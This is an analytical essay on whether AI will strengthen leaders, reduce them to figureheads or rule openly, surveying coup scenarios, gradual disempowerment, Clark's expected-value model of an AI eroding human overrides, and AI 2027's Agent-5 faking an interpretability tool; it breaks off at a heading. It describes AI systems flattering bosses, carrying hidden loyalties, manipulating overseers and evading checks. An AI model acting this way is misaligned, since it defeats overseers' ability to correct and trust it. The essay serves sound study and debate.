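When projected income fell just short of the target instead of just clearing it, models reporting to the chief executive cut an extra 8.1 per cent of the investment budget, while those reporting to the auditor cut an extra 4.3 per cent. Nobody had told the models to help the chief executive, and they had been instructed to be objective. The gap of 3.8 percentage points could be due to chance (p = 0.065), and three of the eight models showed no significant response to the chief executive's bonus. Several of the models were also small or old. A follow-up gave clearer results, with four models responding more strongly to their own boss's bonus than to another executive's.

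If the effect carries over to government, a model that advises the president might favour what benefits him personally, such as good headlines before an election, without his asking. He would be more comfortable but not necessarily more powerful, since he might want honest advice about a failing policy. So and Imas found that explicitly telling models to disregard the bonus removed most of the effect, so the tendency may be correctable once someone has identified the conflict of interest.

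### Who ends up in charge after a coup

The most extreme version of this view is that leaders could use AI to seize power outright. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, notes that even dictators need soldiers to fight for them and civil servants to run the state. AI that surpassed human experts in weapons development, strategy and hacking could make these people unnecessary. Forethought stresses that this would take much more advanced AI than existed at the time. The report describes three routes to such a coup.

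On the first route, a leader replaces staff with AI that is loyal to him alone. Forethought imagines a popular president who deploys AI across the executive branch and demands that it put his directives first, with minimal checks on legality. Officials resign in protest, but the courts let him proceed. In a military version, developers train robots to obey both the law and the head of state but give no clear rule for when the two conflict, so the robots follow some illegal orders. The existing leader ends up in charge and could then replace even the allies who helped him with loyal AI, so he would no longer need human supporters.

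The second route puts the developer in charge. The head of an AI company first replaces his employees with obedient AI systems, then orders those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation passes this loyalty to the next, until the systems the army buys have it too. In Forethought's story, the director of a government AI project does this and eventually has combat robots surround the White House. Until that day, the president's orders would have worked normally and tests of the robots would have found nothing wrong, but she would have had no control over whether she kept her authority. Forethought says people can already train AI systems to deceive users, but that the deception is still basic and easy to discover.

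The third route is exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's. Whoever controls that access could gain power, whether a president, a company executive or a group of officers. In one scenario, the armed forces rely on a single AI adviser. A few officers use superior hacking tools to make it tell all military personnel that a coup already has broad support, and nobody resists.

Governments and companies already have some privileged access to AI models. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, an executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary thirty-day period in which the government can examine the most capable models before release. The newsletter Nonzero complained that the Trump administration had taken Anthropic's Fable model off the market while keeping its own access to Mythos, a version with fewer guardrails. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning advocacy group,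 calls the administration's arrangements a "de facto" licensing system and wants Congress to intervene. These accounts come from critics and describe a temporary advantage, and Anthropic had the same models, but they show how a government can cite security to gain capabilities that its domestic rivals lack.

Forethought's conclusions do not depend on anyone solving alignment. Someone might stage a coup with AI systems that only appeared loyal, and the coup might succeed until the systems took power for themselves. The person giving the orders could therefore turn out to be a figurehead on any of the three routes.

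### The president who was asleep

Rozenshtein illustrates the secrecy and speed of national security AI with a hypothetical cyber operation. At 3:47 a.m. a foreign military's AI probes the control systems of the electrical grid on the American east coast. Thirty milliseconds later, US Cyber Command's AI detects the intrusion and puts the probability that it is preparation for an attack at 99.7 per cent. In under a second the system rules out monitoring, counter-probing and blocking, finds that protocols officials approved earlier authorise a counterattack, and releases malware. Within three minutes it has disrupted the other country's air defences, communications and power grids. An officer learns of the operation at 3:51. The president hears about it at 7:30, and leaders of Congress find out from CNN later that day.

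Rozenshtein offers this as an example of growing presidential power, and in one sense it is. No human staff could have carried out such an attack in three minutes, and neither Congress nor the courts could have interfered. But the attack also happened too quickly for the president to take part in it, even though it made her office more powerful.

Whether the president had effective authority depends on the protocols. If she had studied them, knew that they permitted a counterattack, and could have limited the system to blocking intrusions, her wishes would have determined the outcome while she slept, much as a standing order does. If a predecessor had approved the protocols, or if she had signed them without understanding them, the outcome would have been the same under another president. Even a careful president could only have decided about situations she had imagined beforehand, and she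 might wake to find the country at war.

### The leader's will or a substitute for it

A model of the president's preferences raises the same problem more slowly. Predicting what a leader wants is a normal part of a chief of staff's job, and Rozenshtein presents the model as a replacement for that work. He argues that the model should be compared with human officials, who misread presidents constantly and sometimes ignore them. If the model misread the president less often than they do, it would increase his effective authority.

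This defence works best where the president has a settled view. Goldsmith tested it on a harder case, the American strikes on boats near Venezuela. Donald Trump had said he would not have wanted the second strike that American forces carried out on 2 September 2025. Rozenshtein guessed from Trump's record that he would have wanted it, as long as it brought no bad publicity. A model trained on the same record might well have made the same prediction, and so approved in the president's name a strike he said he would not have wanted. Rozenshtein conceded that Trump's preferences are unstable and that on some questions he may have none.

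The president has no preference for the model to copy on most of the matters it would decide. A president who has promised both cheap energy and clean rivers hasn't said how many wetlands to give up for a pipeline. The model has to choose a balance, and the president might have chosen a different one after hearing from the engineers and the people who live there. Goldsmith made a similar point when he asked what would happen to deliberation, in which officials raise facts that the president did not know. An abstract of Rozenshtein's argument, carried by the Law and Technology Workshop, describes a whole executive branch that "thinks with the President's mind". But presidents can change their minds as they think about a decision, and the model would have only a record of what this president thought before.

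Periodic sampling would catch some of the errors. Suppose agencies put a million decisions a year through the model, and the president reviews a thousand of them at random, or about twenty a week. If the model consistently misjudges a subject that accounts for one decision in a thousand, it will get about a thousand decisions a year wrong. The president's sample would still have more than a one-in-three chance of including none of them. Human officials make mistakes too, but different officials make different ones, whereas the model would repeat its mistake in every agency that used it. The president might also approve a decision he would never have made himself, because the reasons given for it came from his own speeches.

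So the model would match the president's will most closely on the issues he has already thought about, where he needs it least. On other issues, its decisions would substitute for his own, although he could still correct any he learned about.

### When a company builds the model

A government would probably build such a system by adapting a model that a company had already trained. The system's answers would depend heavily on the company's training where the president's speeches gave no guidance. Rozenshtein points out that Meta could not stop the government from using its Llama model, because anyone can download and run it. Even so, the model would still have whatever tendencies Meta gave it.

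A supplier that keeps control of its model can refuse a government's demands, as officials once did. Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* reports that Anthropic would not allow the Pentagon to use its products for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump ordered agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) quotes the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying that American forces would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech". He had a point about accountability, since nobody elected Anthropic. But its refusal also acted as a partial check on the government, as tax officials had under Nixon.

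In April, a federal appeals court declined to pause the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). In August, District Judge Rita Lin ruled the designation unlawful. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her observation that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic even after designating it a risk. However, a Pentagon official said on 3 September that the designation remained in force, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

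Trump had meanwhile tried to prevent such refusals in general. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on 5 June, tells national security agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system their personnel depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though this requirement can be waived for up to a year. The memorandum prohibits unlawful surveillance, but it makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance, and they answer to the president. If the memorandum works as intended, a president who wanted to misuse these systems would not have to persuade the companies that supply them.

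The rule against unapproved changes would do less to limit a company's influence over what the system recommends, because it protects a system the government already has, and a developer forms most of a model's tendencies before delivery. The memorandum does require testing, and it tells agencies to buy from several suppliers, which would let them compare different models' advice. But Forethought warns that auditors might miss a hidden loyalty if the developer's AI were much more capable than their own. In that case, even if no company could switch off the president's system, the president might not know whose preferences it was applying.

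## The view that leaders will keep their offices while AI decides

Some researchers expect that countries will still hold elections, and leaders will still appoint cabinets and sign official documents, while AI systems make more and more of the government's decisions. A president would then become a figurehead without a coup.

This could happen in two ways. Governments might drift into it by giving AI one job after another because it did each one better or more cheaply. Or a single AI system might work towards it, because it could pursue its goal more reliably if people stopped overriding it.

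### A state that needs fewer people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of the drift. They argue that governments have broadly served people partly because people influence them directly, for example by voting, and partly because governments need people's work. This need is easy to overlook because every state so far has had it. A state needs taxpayers to fund it, officials to run it and soldiers to defend it, and any of these people can stop cooperating.

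If companies replace most of their workers with AI, the state will tax AI profits instead of wages, so it will lose less when its citizens are poor or angry. If ministries and armies replace people too, strikes and mutinies will stop being a threat. Elections will continue, but a vote will be almost the only thing a citizen can still withhold, and AI will give the state new ways to influence how people vote.

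Losses in one part of life also make losses elsewhere harder to resist. If citizens try to use the state to protect their jobs, companies that have grown rich by replacing workers can spend some of the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion, and the laws they win let them replace more workers. Meanwhile, courts, auditors and parliamentary committees struggle to follow what they oversee. A committee that wants to examine a million automated decisions will probably need another AI system to summarise them.

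A president might welcome citizens losing power, but Kulveit and colleagues think leaders will lose power too, because decision-makers at every level come under pressure to reduce human involvement, and those who go along eventually replace those who resist. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defends the paper and adds what he thinks is an unstated assumption, that people will increasingly set AI systems to act without asking for approval because waiting for a human is slow. Leaders can lose control this way even if no system disobeys its instructions or conspires with other systems.

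Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of key decisions, among other remedies. Mowshowitz doubts that this would help if the overseers knew they could not make better decisions than the AI and risked losing their jobs by arguing with it. He also warns that "gradual" may mean only a few years. The writer Benjamin Todd, in a summary that Mowshowitz discusses, estimated perhaps five to ten years, but Mowshowitz thinks the point of no return could come sooner.

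Dictators might be no better able than elected leaders to keep control of AI. In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, the legal theorist Veitch (2025) argues that democratic and authoritarian states are both building AI into their basic functions and will both lose the capacity to govern it. Law classifies people's behaviour as legal or illegal and punishes what is illegal. An AI agent is not a legal person and sanctions do not deter it, so Veitch considers it a category mistake to apply legal norms to its decisions. That conclusion goes too far, because a dog is not a legal person either, yet courts can make its owner pay for a bite. His argument is stronger for AI agents that run on decentralised networks and manage their own funds, because a court may find no owner to hold responsible.

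### What oil states can show

Kulveit and colleagues support their argument with the example of rentier states, whose governments rely largely on income from oil or another resource instead of taxes. Saudi Arabia, for example, does not tax its citizens' wages and has no elected national parliament. If AI profits funded governments elsewhere as oil does there, those rulers might also be able to govern without their citizens' consent.

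Oil money does not always have this effect. Norway had been a parliamentary democracy for decades before it found oil, and it remains one. Many countries would already have working democratic institutions when AI income arrived, so the comparison is most worrying for countries whose institutions are weak. Mowshowitz doubts that the link between taxation and representation is crucial. He thinks people's ability to refuse to work, or to rebel, matters more.

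Iran's revolution supports his argument. The shah's government had plenty of oil revenue, but it still needed people to pump the oil and to fight. Oil workers went on strike in late 1978, and in February 1979 the army declared itself neutral and the government fell. AI that ran the oilfields and commanded armed robots would not have gone on strike or declared itself neutral. In this respect the oil comparison understates the danger to citizens.

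But it provides little evidence that leaders would lose power to AI. Oil cannot advise a ruler, and the Saudi king decides how to spend the money it brings in. The history of oil states suggests that citizens can lose power to their rulers, which is closer to the view that AI will strengthen leaders. The further claim that rulers would become figureheads depends on AI being able to think for them, so it cannot be tested with evidence from oil states.

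### A budget in five stages

A leader might lose control without any change in her legal powers. Suppose a country elects a government that promised to move 5 billion a year from roads to childcare, and a new finance minister has to put the promise into the national budget. What she can do depends on how much of the work her ministry has already given to AI.

| Stage | Agenda | Information | Override | Carrying out | Removal |
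|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting: AI writes up the officials' plans | Minister and officials | Officials | Easy | Officials | Cancel the contract |
| Forecasting: AI estimates revenue and the effects of each proposal | Minister and officials | AI | Easy, but against the only forecast she has | Officials | Rebuild a team of forecasters first |
| Options: AI composes three complete budgets | AI, unless she asks for another | AI | Possible, with a deadline close | Officials | Rebuild the budget staff as well |
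| Execution: AI pays bills and moves money during the year | AI | AI | One transfer at a time, afterwards | AI | Payments stop |
| Ratification: AI agrees the budget with the systems that advise other departments and parliament | AI | AI | Legal, but the last AI-written budget stays in force | AI | Nobody left knows how to run the ministry |

At the drafting stage, the minister tells her officials to cut the roads programme, and the AI rewrites the tables. She passes all five tests. At the forecasting stage, the AI forecasts that the cut would eliminate thirty thousand jobs, and she drops it. If the forecast is right, she is better informed than her predecessors were. If the AI overestimates the value of roads, it has in effect made the decision, and the officials who might have pointed out the error have retired.

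Once the AI writes whole budgets, she finds that none of the three it offers moves the 5 billion she promised to move. She asks for a fourth and gets it within an hour, so she still has effective authority over her promise, but she has less over the thousands of items she never thought to ask about. Parliament's budget committee has two weeks to read four thousand pages, so it asks a copy of the same system for a summary.

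At the execution stage, parliament passes the change, but by spring the system has moved 3 billion back to roads because a bridge needed repairs and the childcare centres could not hire staff fast enough to spend their money. Each transfer is sensible and within the rules. The minister can reverse them, but by then the contractors have started work. The system is following a rule that money should not lie idle, not defying anyone as Frederick the Great's officials did.

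At the ratification stage, the minister gives the speech, parliament votes and the head of state signs. The minister is a figurehead if another minister, who had promised to take money from childcare, would have signed much the same budget. But if the system started from the government's manifesto and moved the 5 billion without being told, as it might have, she would have effective authority despite failing every test. She still could not make the system keep serving her aims. She could ask it what budget it would have written for the opposition, but the answer would come from the system she was trying to check.

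### An AI with a reason to keep up appearances

No AI system in the drift argument aims to rule. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that a single system could produce the same result, even if its designers had correctly given it the goal of human welfare. The veto is people's standing power to change or stop what an AI is pursuing. Clark divides its strength into capacity, meaning that a switch exists and someone can throw it, and propensity, meaning how likely they are to do so. An AI could weaken the veto without touching the switch, by making people less inclined to use it.

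His first claim is that the chance of an override lowers what the AI can expect to achieve. Suppose the AI would score 100 points on its goal without interference, and there is a 10 per cent chance of an override, which would lower its score by 50 points on average. Its expected score is then 95 points, and it would gain up to 5 if people stopped overriding it.

Clark considers four responses. The AI could comply, make itself indispensable, influence the people who hold the override, or remove them. Killing everyone would defeat the goal of human welfare, but persuading ministers to leave the AI alone might not. He measures how much better a response is than complying with this formula:

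*R = qΔ − c − p(d′ − d)*

Here *q* is the chance that the attempt works, *Δ* is what it recovers, and *c* is what the AI gives up to make it. The chance that it provokes an override is *p*, the loss from that override is *d′*, and *d* is the loss the AI expected anyway, which is 5 points in the example. Suppose the AI gives up half a point to run a campaign to reassure ministers, which has an even chance of recovering 4 points. If the campaign has a 2 per cent chance of provoking an override that loses the AI 60 points, the AI comes out 0.4 points ahead. If that chance is 5 per cent, the AI comes out 1.25 points behind and does better to comply. Ministers can therefore deter manipulation even if they are only slightly likely to notice it.

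The incentive also weakens as overrides become rarer. If the chance of an override were 2 per cent, the AI would expect to lose only 1 point, and the same campaign would lose it more points than it could save. Such a system would therefore have little reason to manipulate a government that had already drifted into approving nearly everything.

Clark assumes that the AI acts as if it were maximising one consistent objective and needs time to achieve it. He also assumes that the AI's goal is "settled", meaning that it sees no value in being corrected. This last assumption is the most open to doubt, because an AI unsure what ministers wanted could learn from an override, and one that expected to make mistakes would benefit if someone caught them. Clark accepts that his argument does not apply to such systems and that researchers disagree about how common settled goals are.

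Clark's argument also makes an assumption about what counts as welfare. If the AI's goal includes people's ability to govern themselves, manipulating ministers harms everyone they govern, and that may be enough to deter the AI. The harm is much smaller if the AI counts only the ministers' own loss of autonomy. Under Clark's simplifying assumptions, if manipulation would improve the AI's results by 1 per cent, this smaller harm would deter it only if at least 1 per cent of the population held the override. In a country of 60 million that is 600,000 people, and a cabinet has about twenty. Clark concedes that his argument excludes every developed philosophical theory on which it matters whether the governed govern themselves. He thinks it is still relevant because developers train AI on what they can measure, and self-government is hard to measure.

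Clark admits that his first claim is nearly true by definition. The second, that a benevolent AI might keep the override formally in place but make it ineffective, follows only under his assumptions. It does not establish that any existing system meets those assumptions or how much such a system would gain. His model also covers only one round of decisions, so it cannot predict how far ministers' willingness to override would eventually fall.

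Even so, he identifies a real difficulty for anyone watching a government from outside. Suppose a minister rejects ten of the system's proposals in its first year and none in its fifth. Her behaviour would be the same whether she had learned from an accurate record that the system deserves her trust or the system had shaped what she sees so that she never objects. Clark argues that once people can no longer evaluate what an AI does, informed trust becomes impossible, even if the AI never deceives them. That seems too strict, since patients can have good reasons to trust a surgeon without understanding surgery, as long as someone else keeps track of who survives.

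### The president and the committee in *AI 2027*

The best-known story about leaders in this position is *AI 2027*, by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues (2025). In it, an American company called OpenBrain builds Agent-4, an AI that does research better than people and secretly works against them. After a whistleblower reveals evidence of this in October 2027, the government and the company set up a joint Oversight Committee, which must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The scenario has two endings, and in both the committee votes 6–4. The committee has effective authority at that point, because the outcome would have been different if two members had switched sides.

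In the "race" ending, the committee votes to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve its own interests. Agent-5 knows what evidence would make the committee stop and ensures that none appears. It builds a tool for reading AI systems' thoughts that gives accurate results in every test but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. When China's leader offers large concessions for a pause, the company's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" and he nods.

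That nod, in November 2027, may be the last important decision the president makes. By the end of the year, cabinet members and military leaders are talking to Agent-5 for hours a day, and it has begun to adjust its advice to suit its own aims. It avoids an open coup because people could probably still switch it off. In Clark's terms, people still have the capacity to override it but have lost the propensity. They lose the capacity later, as Agent-5 takes on military work and directs the building of robot factories.

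In one ending of the scenario AI 2027, an AI system called Agent-5 still needs permission for high-level decisions in mid-2028, and almost always gets it. The following year, the American and Chinese governments conclude a peace agreement and replace their AI systems with a shared one, which the old systems have secretly designed to serve their own interests. Leaders go on leading as part of a "charade", and most people believe that AI has made them rich and safe. In 2030 the new system kills nearly everyone.

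In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes to reassess. Researchers catch Agent-4 lying, shut it down, and replace it with systems whose reasoning people can read. The president merges the leading AI projects. A new committee of five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the president, must approve any change to the systems' rules. Members can read one another's conversations with the AI, so nobody can secretly use it to plot against the rest.

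This president keeps much more authority. An AI called Safer-3 sets out three strategies towards China, and he chooses to race for victory, although Safer-3 predicts that more time for caution would reduce the risk of losing control of its successors. Safer-3 influences his agenda, but he makes the choice. However, he now shares control of the AI's rules with unelected executives. The committee also decides how much campaign advice the AI may give in the presidential election. It gives both main parties equal access, partly because members fear that someone would expose an unfair arrangement.

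His authority also depends on the AI being aligned. By April 2028 a superintelligent system has arrived, and AI has written most of the tests and arguments for trusting it. In a note to the race ending, Kokotajlo and colleagues borrow C. S. Lewis's word "Conditioners" for those who can shape all later generations as they please. The Conditioners are Agent-4 and its Chinese counterparts in the race ending and the Oversight Committee in the slowdown. Rodriguez and Cox describe the scenario as ending in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

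Kokotajlo and colleagues present *AI 2027* as an attempt at prediction, not a recommendation. They found the slowdown ending harder to write because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus called the scenario a "work of fiction", and Kokotajlo later pushed back his estimate of when AI could write code on its own, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The story shows that a committee could keep its legal powers and the off switch for months after losing any prospect of using them, though it cannot show how likely either ending is. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group has since proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, partly by requiring more openness from AI companies and by spreading power among more companies and countries.

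### Whether aligned AI would warn its principals

Kulveit and colleagues write in *Position*, the version of their paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not prevent the drift toward losing control, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. An AI that pursued what its principals wanted would presumably warn them if they were about to lose control, but Kulveit and colleagues deny that this is enough.

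Several critics disagreed with *Gradual Disempowerment* in a discussion on the forum LessWrong. One doubts that the drift could happen if developers could align each AI with its designers' intentions at little extra cost. Another imagines a warning in which someone asks an AI what is going to happen, the AI predicts something bad, and the person asks what to do about it. The AI might even suggest new ways for rivals to cooperate.

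The finance minister could use such advice before letting the system move money without approval. She might ask it whether her successors could still refuse its budgets. An honest system might advise her to keep forty forecasters and have people run the payments one week a year. Politicians usually care about their own power, so many would listen.

However, the commenter who imagined the warning also doubts that it would be enough, citing a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", which holds that an AI does not make unwise people wise by satisfying their preferences. The minister may want both to keep control of the budget and to cut her ministry's costs before an election, and which she puts first may depend on which consequence the AI stresses. If she dismisses the forecasters after an honest warning, the system has done what she wanted, but her successor has still lost the means of checking it.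 The system could instead press its warning until she gave way, but then it would be steering her. She might also accept the warning and hand over the work anyway, for fear of falling behind governments that already had.

A comment on the LessWrong copy of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* suggests that corrigibility would solve the problem. A corrigible AI helps people correct it instead of protecting its current goal. It would not have the settled goal that Clark's argument requires, and it would have a reason to preserve the minister's ability to override it. But developers would have to want a corrigible system, succeed in training one, and decide whose corrections it should accept.

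That choice matters because an AI aligned with the president would warn her, but it might not warn parliament and might help her against it. One of the LessWrong critics expects power to concentrate in some people's hands instead of passing from everyone to AI. If this critic is right, the drift argument is correct about citizens but not about leaders, and the likelier danger is a ruler with total control.

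The economist Tyler Cowen has also criticised the paper. Mowshowitz thinks Cowen assumes that people will own every AI system and so control it, and replies that many owners will choose to let their systems run themselves. The same LessWrong critic points out that shareholders today receive profits despite having little idea what their companies are doing. This is a good answer to the fear that AI would leave everyone poor, but a weaker one to the fear that nobody would govern it, because people can have a large income without making the decisions, as Queen Victoria did while her ministers governed.

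*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* notes that people who hand work to AI may still be able to make the decisions, replace the system and change the arrangement. An aligned AI's warning would therefore help the finance minister most at the forecasting stage, while she could still find people to check it and take the work back. By the ratification stage, she might get the same warning but have nobody left who could act on it.

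## The view that AI will or should rule openly

Some people predict that AI will rule openly, holding nominal as well as effective authority, and a few defend this as better than government by politicians. Someone can hold either view without the other, for example by expecting AI to take charge and dreading it. If ministers only sign decisions that AI systems have already made, citizens might reasonably ask why they still need ministers. Under open rule, they would at least know what was governing them.

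### Musk's prediction

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, Tesla and the AI company xAI, is the most prominent person to say that AI will be in charge. In an interview on 5 February 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether a small minority of humans would still control the AIs of the future. Musk said he did not think that "humans will be in control of something that is vastly more intelligent". He guessed that AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in five or six years, and that human intelligence would eventually make up less than 1 per cent of the total. He said people could still try to give AI the right values. He thought the closest picture of a good outcome was probably Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which AIs called Minds run a rich and easygoing society.

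In July, the editor of The Economist asked Elon Musk whether he was sure that humans would no longer be in control in ten years. According to *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a partial transcript, he answered, "I think it is unlikely." He evidently meant that human control was unlikely, because he added that it is hard to imagine chimpanzees being in charge of something far cleverer. He also partly endorsed this outcome, saying that people probably shouldn't press a stop button even if they had one, because the most likely result is abundance for everyone.

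Musk leaves politicians a small role. He told Patel that the biggest danger might be a government using AI and robots to suppress its own people, and that the best protection was limited government, with the executive, legislature and courts checking one another. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* reports that he wants governments to "issue people cheques" once machines do most of the work. According to Fortune, he wants companies to review one another's models and the government to act only on a security problem that a company had flagged and was not working to fix.

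Musk predicts that humans will lose control, but he does not say in these remarks that an AI would hold office. Humans could lose control while presidents still gave speeches and signed laws, so his prediction fits a future with human figureheads as well as it fits open AI rule.

Musk also assumes that greater intelligence brings control, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny. Soldiers obey a president because they recognise the authority of her office, and an AI might do the same if people had trained it to. The chimpanzee comparison doesn't cover this possibility, because chimpanzees did not build humans or choose their values. Musk hopes that training can give AI values that last after it has outgrown its makers. Training that could do this might also produce an AI that accepts human instructions, and his optimism has little basis if such training is impossible. The Economist notes that optimism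 also suits his business interests.

### The case for an AI ruler

Ted Lechterman, a philosopher at IE University in Spain, notes in Interaksyon's *Could AI replace politicians?* (2026) that few people have argued outright for handing all political power to machines. But the case is easy to make from common complaints about politicians.

Politicians often misjudge the effects of their policies, and highly capable AI should predict them better. Politicians also want money, power and re-election. An AI need not have these motives, so it could close a useless military base even in a marginal constituency. And politicians can listen to very few people. A minister working 2,000 hours a year would need about 5,000 years to talk for ten minutes with each of 60 million citizens, while an AI could talk to all of them in a week and remember what they said.

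The political scientist Robert Dahl objected to rule by the wise because no group of people had ever shown the knowledge and virtue it demands. Rost (2026) points out in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that a superintelligent system might meet the demand for knowledge, and that anyone who sided with Dahl would then need a deeper objection. Epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, also insults some citizens by giving their more educated neighbours more power. AI rule would avoid this insult because it would give no citizen more political power than another.

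Each part of this case rests on assumptions that may be false. An AI has no constituency to please, but the company that trained it has shareholders, and Lechterman notes that chatbots pick up biases from their data and their programmers. Attention to everyone is worth little if the system has already decided how much their wishes count. The claim about judgement is strongest for predicting a policy's effects and weakest for choosing a country's goals. The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that a diverse group that deliberates can outperform the best individual expert. Nobody knows whether her argument holds against an AI whose abilities differ in kind from any human group's, but a country ruled by a single AI would lose the people most likely to notice the AI's mistakes.

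### Software delegates

Lechterman describes three ways of bringing AI into politics. The most modest is to give a chatbot a politician's job. A chatbot named Alisa challenged Vladimir Putin for the Russian presidency in 2017, and another named Sam ran for office in New Zealand. Albania's AI minister and the AI leader of a Japanese party are other examples. Lechterman thinks chatbots are badly suited to such jobs, which involve supervising staff, negotiating with colleagues and taking responsibility for what happens.

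The physicist César Hidalgo proposes removing politicians instead of replacing them. Each citizen would program an AI agent with her own political preferences, and the agents would negotiate with one another to settle disagreements and write the laws. A nurse with no time for politics could still be represented on every bill. Lechterman's third possibility is algocracy, a political order in which algorithms make the binding decisions and humans have no part.

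Hidalgo's scheme and a full algocracy would both replace elected politicians, but they differ in who has effective authority. If enough people under Hidalgo's scheme changed their minds about nuclear power, their agents would bargain differently and the law would change. In a full algocracy, the law would change only if the system gave weight to what people wanted.

The outcome would still depend heavily on the rules of the negotiation. Suppose a town is deciding how much to spend on a swimming pool. Forty per cent of residents want to spend nothing, 35 per cent want to spend 10 million and 25 per cent want to spend 12 million. If the agents adopt the most popular figure, the town spends nothing. If they adopt the middle voter's figure, it spends 10 million, and if they take the average, it spends 6.5 million. The residents' preferences are the same in each case, so whoever wrote the rule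 has decided whether they get a pool.

Lechterman's main worry about the scheme is that the experts who design the algorithms would become the real kingmakers. A vote would probably be the only legitimate way to authorise them, and it would bring back representation in another form. The delegates would also share a weakness with Rozenshtein's model of the president's preferences, because they could bargain only from the views their owners held before the debate began. Lechterman prefers tools that help people deliberate, such as the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that has helped trial groups reach agreement on divisive questions.

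### Knowing better and having the right to command

The philosopher David Estlund's argument in *Democratic Authority* (2008) grants that some people know better than others what a government should do. It can be set out in four steps:

1. Knowing what people ought to do does not by itself give anyone the right to order them to do it.
2. A right to give orders and back them with force needs a justification that every reasonable citizen could accept.
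3. Reasonable citizens can disagree about who knows best.
4. Superior knowledge therefore does not establish a right to rule.

A doctor may know that her patient should stop smoking, but she can't fine him for lighting a cigarette. Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of inferring that someone who knows better has the right to command. He had human experts in mind, but his argument also applies to AI.

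The best reply comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. On his "service conception", an authority is legitimate when following its directives helps people do what they already have reason to do better than relying on their own judgement would. Suppose a valley is about to flood. Everyone has reason to leave, but if they all choose their own route, they will block the bridge. On this view, an AI that assigns each household a road has a claim to be obeyed, not just consulted. The households need to know that its past evacuations went well, but they don't need to understand its calculations.

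Rost considers this the most promising route to legitimacy for an AI ruler, but sees two difficulties. The AI's decisions might change the world so much that nobody could tell how things would have gone without it, and a capable enough system could influence the statistics that people used to judge it. Raz's reply also works only if people already share a goal. Everyone in the valley wants to escape the flood, but citizens who disagree about whether to spend on roads or childcare have no common goal for the AI to serve. The reply therefore supports giving AI binding authority over particular technical tasks much more than it supports letting AI choose a country's priorities.

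### Taking part in what nobody can follow

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the Irish legal philosopher John Danaher argues that algocracy threatens the legitimacy of government even when its decisions are good. He uses "algocracy" more broadly than Lechterman, to cover systems in which algorithms shape public decisions as well as those in which they make them. He argues that public decisions which coerce people are legitimate only if people can take part in making them and can understand the reasons for them, and that growing reliance on algorithms reduces both participation and understanding.

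Danaher considered two responses to such systems: resisting them and finding ways for people to live with them. He doubted that either would work unless people gave up other things they value. For instance, a country that banned the algorithms would lose whatever better decisions they made.

One reply is that few citizens understand how they are governed now. Hardly anyone has read the tax code or could explain a central bank's forecasting model, and most people don't think this makes taxes illegitimate. An AI might even make government easier to understand, because it could explain to every household how a new tax applies to its own income and answer questions at any hour.

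In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consult a program that estimated how likely an offender was to commit another crime, provided they were warned about its limitations. The developer kept the program's workings a trade secret. A legislature could end that kind of secrecy by requiring disclosure. Rost calls it opacity and distinguishes it from incomprehensibility, in which people have full access to the reasoning and still can't follow it. A diligent reader can follow even a 200-page judgment because she thinks in much the same way as the judge.

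The reply also does not address participation. A household that understood why the AI had raised its taxes would still have had no say in the increase. Explanations help people take part only if some official, court or assembly can act on their objections.

### The kind master

Republican philosophers, named for a tradition of thought about freedom rather than the American party, object to rule by AI even if it is wise, open and generous. Philip Pettit, the best-known of them, defines freedom as non-domination, meaning that nobody has uncontrolled power to interfere in your life. His standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never give an unwelcome order, but the slave lives well only as long as the master chooses. An AI far more capable than the people it governed, such as Tegmark's benevolent dictator, would have the same power over them, so they would be unfree even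 if it never misused that power.

A defender of AI rule could answer that the ruler need not have such power. Engineers might build it so that it could not act outside certain limits, or several AI systems might check one another. This is the right kind of answer because it would remove the power rather than rely on nobody abusing it. But the limits would have to hold against a system better than its builders at finding ways around them. The people would also need to control the limits, or whoever could change them would become the new ruler.

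She could also say that other things matter besides freedom of this kind. Many people already live at the mercy of employers, landlords and police officers, and an AI government might protect them from all three. If it also halved the number of children who died, parents might reasonably think the loss of freedom worth it. Pettit identifies something that people would lose under even the best AI ruler, but he doesn't show how much of it they should be willing to give up for such gains.

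### Rost's six conditions

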